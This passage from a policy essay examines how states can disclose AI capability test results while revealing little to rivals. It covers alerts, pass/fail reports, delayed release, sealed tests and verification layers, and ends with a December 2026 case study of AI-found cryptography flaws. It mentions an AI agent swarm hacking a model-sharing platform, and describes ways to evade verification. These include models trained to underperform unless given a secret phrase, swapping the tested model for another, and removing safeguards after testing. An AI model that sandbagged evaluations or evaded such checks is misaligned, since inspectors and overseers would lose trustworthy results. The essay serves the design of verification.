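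The victim couldn't verify the alert's most important claim, that the intrusion was an accident. A state that attacked deliberately could send the same message as cover. An alert may still calm a crisis if it arrives before the victim discovers the intrusion, since an attacker would normally prefer to stay hidden. It would be less convincing after the victim had complained.

How much the alert adds depends on what Beijing would have found out anyway. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the news became public. An alert to China about that incident would mainly have delivered the news sooner. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, an alert could have revealed something Beijing might otherwise never have learned.

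The threshold for sending an alert also matters, and the two governments haven't announced one. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States has a secret model with great cyber ability. If only grave incidents require an alert, a country with such a model might send an alert in 30% of months, and a country without such a model in 5%. A single alert would raise Beijing's estimate from 20% to 60%, since (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.6. A month without an alert would lower it only to about 16%.

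If the two countries also reported minor incidents, the monthly figures might be 60% and 40%, and an alert would raise the estimate only to about 27%. Each alert would reveal less because countries with ordinary models would also send many, although the number of alerts over a year could still reveal the secret. A high threshold spares both governments many trivial messages, but it also makes the first alert the most revealing, and an official who knows this may hesitate to send it.

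## Choosing a form of disclosure that gives away less

An official who hesitates to send an alert, or to give a partner the test results it has requested, has options besides a full report or silence. The state can report less, report later or tell fewer people. It may also be able to have a machine run the test and show the other side only the result.

| Form | What a rival still learns | What the reader loses | How it can fail |
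|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and procedures only | Which dangers the state takes seriously | Evidence that the safeguards work | The choice of safeguards reveals the test result |
| Pass or fail | Which side of a threshold the model is on | How close it came | Repeated tests add up to a score |
| Score range | The score, give or take half the range | Small changes | The sender picks a flattering range |
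| Delayed release | Everything, eventually | Time to prepare | The rival finds it first |
| Confidential report | Nothing, unless it leaks or the recipients' actions reveal it | Any check by outsiders | A recipient leaks it or uses it to attack |
| Sealed test | The answer | Everything except the answer | The machine, the test or the model is the wrong one |

A state can combine these forms. For example, it can send the pass-or-fail result of a sealed test to one government now and publish it in a year.

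### Safeguards and procedures without results

The least revealing report describes which models a state tests, what harms it tests for, who reviews the results and what the reviewers can order. Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes share most such material with their network by default, including standards for judging risk and lessons about building a testing institute. Thurnherr sorts items by whether they are proprietary and whether a leak would help someone build a more capable or more dangerous system. An item that raises both concerns might still go to a trusted ally.

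A rival could safely receive much of what Thurnherr would share by default. The rival may need some of it, since two governments can't run an incident alert system until they agree on what counts as an incident.

A description of safeguards can give away a test result. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that sets capability thresholds. A model that crosses one needs extra safeguards or must stay unreleased. If a company with such a policy announces extra safeguards for a new model, a rival can infer that the model crossed the threshold, or that the company couldn't rule it out. The company could hide this by putting the same safeguards on every new model, but customers of the weaker models would then face unnecessary restrictions.

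A partner that reads only about procedures learns that the developer looks for danger, but not whether it found any. That is enough for officials who want to compare methods, but not for a ministry deciding whether to rely on the model.

If an agreement limits only the size of training runs, inspectors don't need test results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and restrict the connections between them. A group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and slow links to everything else could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to enter the building but wouldn't need the developer's code.

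### Pass or fail, and score ranges

A report that gives only a pass or a fail can still tell a rival a lot. Suppose a rival thinks a model's score on a cyberattack test is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the rival's best estimate is 50. If the state reports whether the score is above an agreed threshold of 80, that estimate rises to 90 if it is and falls to 40 if it isn't.

The table shows how far off the rival would be, on average, if it always guessed the middle of the range the report leaves open.

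| Report | Rival's average error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Above or below 80 | 17 |
| Above or below 50 | 12.5 |
| A range 20 points wide | 5 |
| A range 10 points wide | 2.5 |
| The exact score | 0 |

On average, a threshold of 80 protects more than a threshold of 50, but the protection depends heavily on which result is reported. After a report of "below 80", the rival's estimate is off by 20 points on average, compared with only 5 after "above 80". A high threshold therefore protects weak models much better than strong ones, which are the models a state most wants to hide.

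Repeated questions also weaken this protection. If inspectors can ask whether the score is above 50, then 75, then 87.5, each answer halves the remaining range, and seven answers narrow it to less than a point. An agreement should therefore fix the threshold before the test and limit how often the inspectors can change it.

Disclosing only whether a model's score passes a threshold, such as 80, hurts an ally more than a rival. The ally can't tell a score of 81 from one of 99, or see that a model has climbed from 20 to 79 in a year. Developers may also train models to score just under the threshold, as car makers once tuned engines for emissions tests.

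Score ranges restore some of the detail but can mislead when a score is near a boundary. If the ranges are 60 to 80 and 80 to 100, a model that improves from 79 to 81 appears to have jumped from about 70 to about 90. The sender must also choose the ranges before seeing the score, because recipients may assume the worst about a range chosen afterwards. Grossman's apple buyers assumed that "at least six" meant six. If a state volunteers that its score is "between 60 and 100", an ally that wants a capable model may assume 60, while a rival that fears one may assume 100.

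### Delayed release

A state can also wait to publish a finding in full until it is less useful to an attacker. Software researchers have long done this with security flaws. According to Landolt and colleagues, the practice works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, defenders can fix it before attackers are likely to find it, and users install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an exploit. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet, because models can find the same flaw in many places with little effort and can turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

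*The Oracle's Gambit* models a laboratory that decides how long to reserve a new AI model for defenders before releasing it to everyone. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or learn it from the patch once it is released, and build an exploit.

Landolt and colleagues estimated the chance that each step in exploiting or patching a flaw succeeds in a given week. With Claude Mythos Preview, the chance is 31% for finding the flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. A step with a weekly chance of p takes 1/p weeks on average. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, which takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks. The defender has to find the flaw, write and test a patch, and then spend a week shipping it, which takes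 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10 weeks. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker usually finishes first.

An attacker limited to the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview usually finishes first. In the full calculation, with two flaws to fix, the laboratory's best choice is to give only defenders access to Mythos Preview for 24 weeks, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than immediate public release would. Withholding it from everyone would not give defenders this advantage, because they too would have only Opus 4.6. In practice, Anthropic gave defenders early access, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

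The 24-week figure deserves little trust, because the weekly chances come from five simulated experts, all running on the AI model GPT-5.1, and the best window depends on an assumed loss from delay. The finding that defenders should get a head start is more reliable. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases for each new model they studied.

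The model fits a rival state poorly because the attacker in it depends on the laboratory for AI, while a state with its own developers doesn't have to wait for the release date. Some open-source models had roughly matched Mythos Preview at finding bugs after about two months, much less than 24 weeks. Once a rival can probably make the discovery itself, further delay mainly harms defenders who haven't heard about it. The release date should therefore depend on how quickly the rival is catching up, and a fixed period such as 90 days will often be wrong.

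### Confidential reports

If the state tells defenders privately, they don't have to wait for publication. In Ding's model, a confidential channel sharply reduced how often the rival sped up. The channel protects the state only as long as the recipients keep quiet, and each new recipient adds risk. If each has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten recipients and 64% with fifty.

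Thurnherr also warns that companies may stop cooperating. A testing institute often depends on companies to share results voluntarily. If the institute passes those results on too widely, companies may withhold future ones, and the institute may not know what to ask for.

Even without a leak, the recipients' behaviour can reveal the secret. If several ministries replace the same software in the same month, a rival's spies may well investigate why. A recipient may also prefer to exploit the finding. An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw from a company can use it in attacks until someone repairs it.

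Two rivals might instead report to a third party that neither controls, which would tell each side only whether the other had complied. That spares them from trusting each other, but both would have to trust the third party's staff and computers with their most sensitive results.

### Lessons from warhead inspections

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. To verify a treaty that limits warheads, they need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the country that owns it can't let them see the design.

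One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only a conclusion. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such instruments. A device might check whether an object contains at least an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium, then light a green or red lamp.

The owner worries that the device secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors worry that it always shows green. The two sides can build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart, but this might not reveal a well-hidden trick.

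Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way around this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their protocol, no instrument records the secret, so nobody has to trust a computer to hide it.

The inspectors start with a reference warhead they believe is genuine, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile. They want to know whether a second object is identical to it. A machine fires neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the raw counts would form a picture of the design.

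To prevent this, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the test. If the owner knows that 300 neutrons will reach a certain detector and the agreed total is 1,000, it loads 700. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank picture. The owner also adds random variation to the starting counts so that small differences between detectors reveal nothing.

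A dishonest owner might try to match the starting counts to a fake. If the fake lets 450 neutrons through, the owner could load 550 and still reach 1,000. But the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other object. Half the time, the set that starts at 550 ends up behind the reference warhead and reads 850, which exposes the fraud. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about one in a thousand.

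Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations. In 2016 Philippe and colleagues demonstrated it physically, using small cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warhead parts.

### Sealed tests for AI models

When an AI model is tested, the developer wants to hide the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and the tester wants to hide the questions so that nobody can train a model on them. Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting both with a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

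The two sides first agree on a test program and inspect its code. The developer then sends encrypted weights, and the tester sends encrypted questions. The two sides release the keys only after the chip proves with a digital signature that it is running the agreed program and nothing else. The program runs the test, outputs the agreed answer and a hash of the weights, and erases everything else.

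Researchers have built working versions. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran standard benchmarks this way on a model from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. Phala Network, a company that sells secure computing, and its collaborators tested Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found that the protection slowed most queries by less than 7% on models of up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

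Security is the weaker point, because one of the two governments will normally have the chip in its own building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and could also undermine Nvidia's protection. A national intelligence service could presumably do better. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state. China would also have to trust chips that American companies designed.

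A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like the hashes Anthropic published for unfixed flaws. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the output came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced such a proof for a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

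Leading models are probably much larger, and dangerous-capability tests are long. If a cyberattack exercise took 5,000 such runs, proving them all would take 1,250 hours of computing, even for this small model. The developer also has to see the questions to run the model on them, and the proof doesn't show that the exercise's simulated network behaved correctly. For now, cryptographic proofs suit short question-and-answer tests better than long exercises.

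Both methods still reveal the answer. Even if the test is perfectly sealed, reporting a score above 80 raises the rival's estimate from 50 to 90.

### What a sealed test leaves unproved

The most serious gap is that a state can submit one model for testing and use another. Inspectors can check whether the two are identical by comparing their hashes, but only if they can get a trustworthy hash of the model in use. For a public service, they might get one by checking randomly chosen servers, much as warhead inspectors might pick a reference warhead from a deployed missile. A military would be far less willing to let inspectors near its systems.

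According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspecting state must check that test results are correct and that declared models and their outputs came from the training and use that the developer describes. It must also account for all the work done in known data centres and rule out hidden ones. A sealed test helps mainly with the test results. For the rest, the paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually work alone.

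| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | The chip's maker may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters help estimate total computing, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat it |
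| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Combining layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together miss only one in eight. But a government that confines a secret project to a few loyal officers may defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

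States could start using the layers that rely on people almost immediately. The others need years of engineering, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until it is finished. The scheme also covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Removing a model's safeguards after the test takes far less computing, so inspectors might miss it.

The other gap is elicitation. The chip can prove that it ran the agreed program, but not that the program drew out the model's full capabilities. A developer could train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the science of testing was too immature to verify many important properties, however good the security.

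Sealed hardware offers a partial remedy, because a developer could load its own elicitation method into the sealed environment and improve the model's score without showing inspectors the method. The inspectors still couldn't tell whether the developer had supplied its best method. An agreement could discourage cheating by penalising a state whose model later proved far more capable than its test had indicated, but the penalty would have to outweigh the benefit of hiding a military advantage.

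### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The best recent example of a staged disclosure concerns the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that, after the companies had reported the weaknesses in confidence, Washington informed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) through classified channels. The internet company Cloudflare was also told. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted that "we were briefed on something", according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

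The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA attributed the discoveries to unnamed AI companies. The Financial Times named the companies a day later, and they confirmed it on 5 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

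| Withheld | What the omission protects | What outsiders could still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the algorithms | Systems that still use them | Possibly a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography |
| Methods | The attack, and how testers got the models to find it | Unreleased models at two companies can make such discoveries |
| Exact discovery dates | How fast the models are improving, and how long US agencies have known | The discoveries came in "recent months" |

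The names were the hardest to protect. Within hours of the NSA's notice, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had guessed that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which protect much of the internet's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. His *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) observed that the notice told operators to look for all elliptic curves except two with longer keys, but not for RSA, an older method. The NSA had also accepted a mixture of old and new methods that it used to discourage, which suggested haste. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) concluded from the NSA's continued approval of RSA that AI had probably made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem RSA's security depends on.

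These guesses may be wrong. Prince told people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Hurst (2026) replies in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the NSA's 2025 guidance already preferred the same longer keys, so the new notice might have looked the same without any discovery. This objection also suggests that an agency could keep such a secret better by giving only advice it would have given anyway. But defenders need to know which systems to replace first, and any advice that tells them will also help an attacker decide where to look.

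Some information became public before the government said anything. On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. The report, quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), named the mathematical problems, including the one that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on.

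Because the companies made their discoveries separately, rivals could also tell that success didn't depend on one team's luck. A third laboratory with a comparable model therefore has good reason to try. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

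How quickly defenders can act therefore matters. The companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, while the NCSC still gives organisations until the end of 2030 for their most important systems. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of finding the weaknesses for itself. It would have about a 30% chance of finding them by mid-2027 and a 92% chance by the end of 2030. Secrecy might therefore protect the companies' own systems reasonably well, but not an organisation that waits for the British deadline. It does even less for messages that adversaries have already recorded and can decrypt later.

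Britain's reaction shows what a confidential report can achieve. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat, but he wouldn't name the algorithms. He in effect gave a pass or fail on the Americans' claim, on behalf of a government that had seen more than the public. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). However, a close ally's word carries less weight in Beijing than in London, and the companies didn't publish a hash of their findings, which would have let anyone check later what they had known in December.

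Markets reacted badly to the vagueness. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages. The NSA warned of a significant threat and, on the same day, joined two other federal bodies in stating that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cybersecurity shares rose sharply and cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership, fell more than 16% overnight to near $50,000 by 4 December. It also reports other causes of the fall, including a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October.

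The companies' statement on 5 December didn't reassure investors for long. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. One afternoon's trading is weak evidence, but the companies hadn't said in the statement whether the flaws affected bitcoin's cryptography.

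On balance, the companies withheld the right things, because a rival that guesses the algorithm still has to find the attack, which may take months or years. The avoidable mistakes came from poor coordination, as agencies, companies and briefed executives published different hints on different days.

### A decision procedure

1. Decide who needs the report and what they will use it for. An engineer choosing which systems to replace needs different facts from a diplomat judging whether a treaty partner has complied.
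2. Choose the least revealing form that could change that person's decision. A report too vague to help the reader may still help the rival.
3. For each answer the report could give, and for silence, estimate what the rival would believe and do next.
4. If people need the finding to protect themselves, tell them in confidence first. Plan to publish when they have finished their repairs or when the rival has probably found it, whichever comes sooner.
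5. If a rival has to be able to rely on the answer, agree beforehand on the test, the threshold and the number of repeats, and on how both sides will confirm that the tested model is the one in use.
6. Gather everything that agencies, allies and companies plan to publish on the subject, and show it to a few trusted experts who don't know the secret. If they can guess it in an afternoon, so can the rival.
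7. Review what remains secret every few months, and whenever another developer publishes a comparable result.
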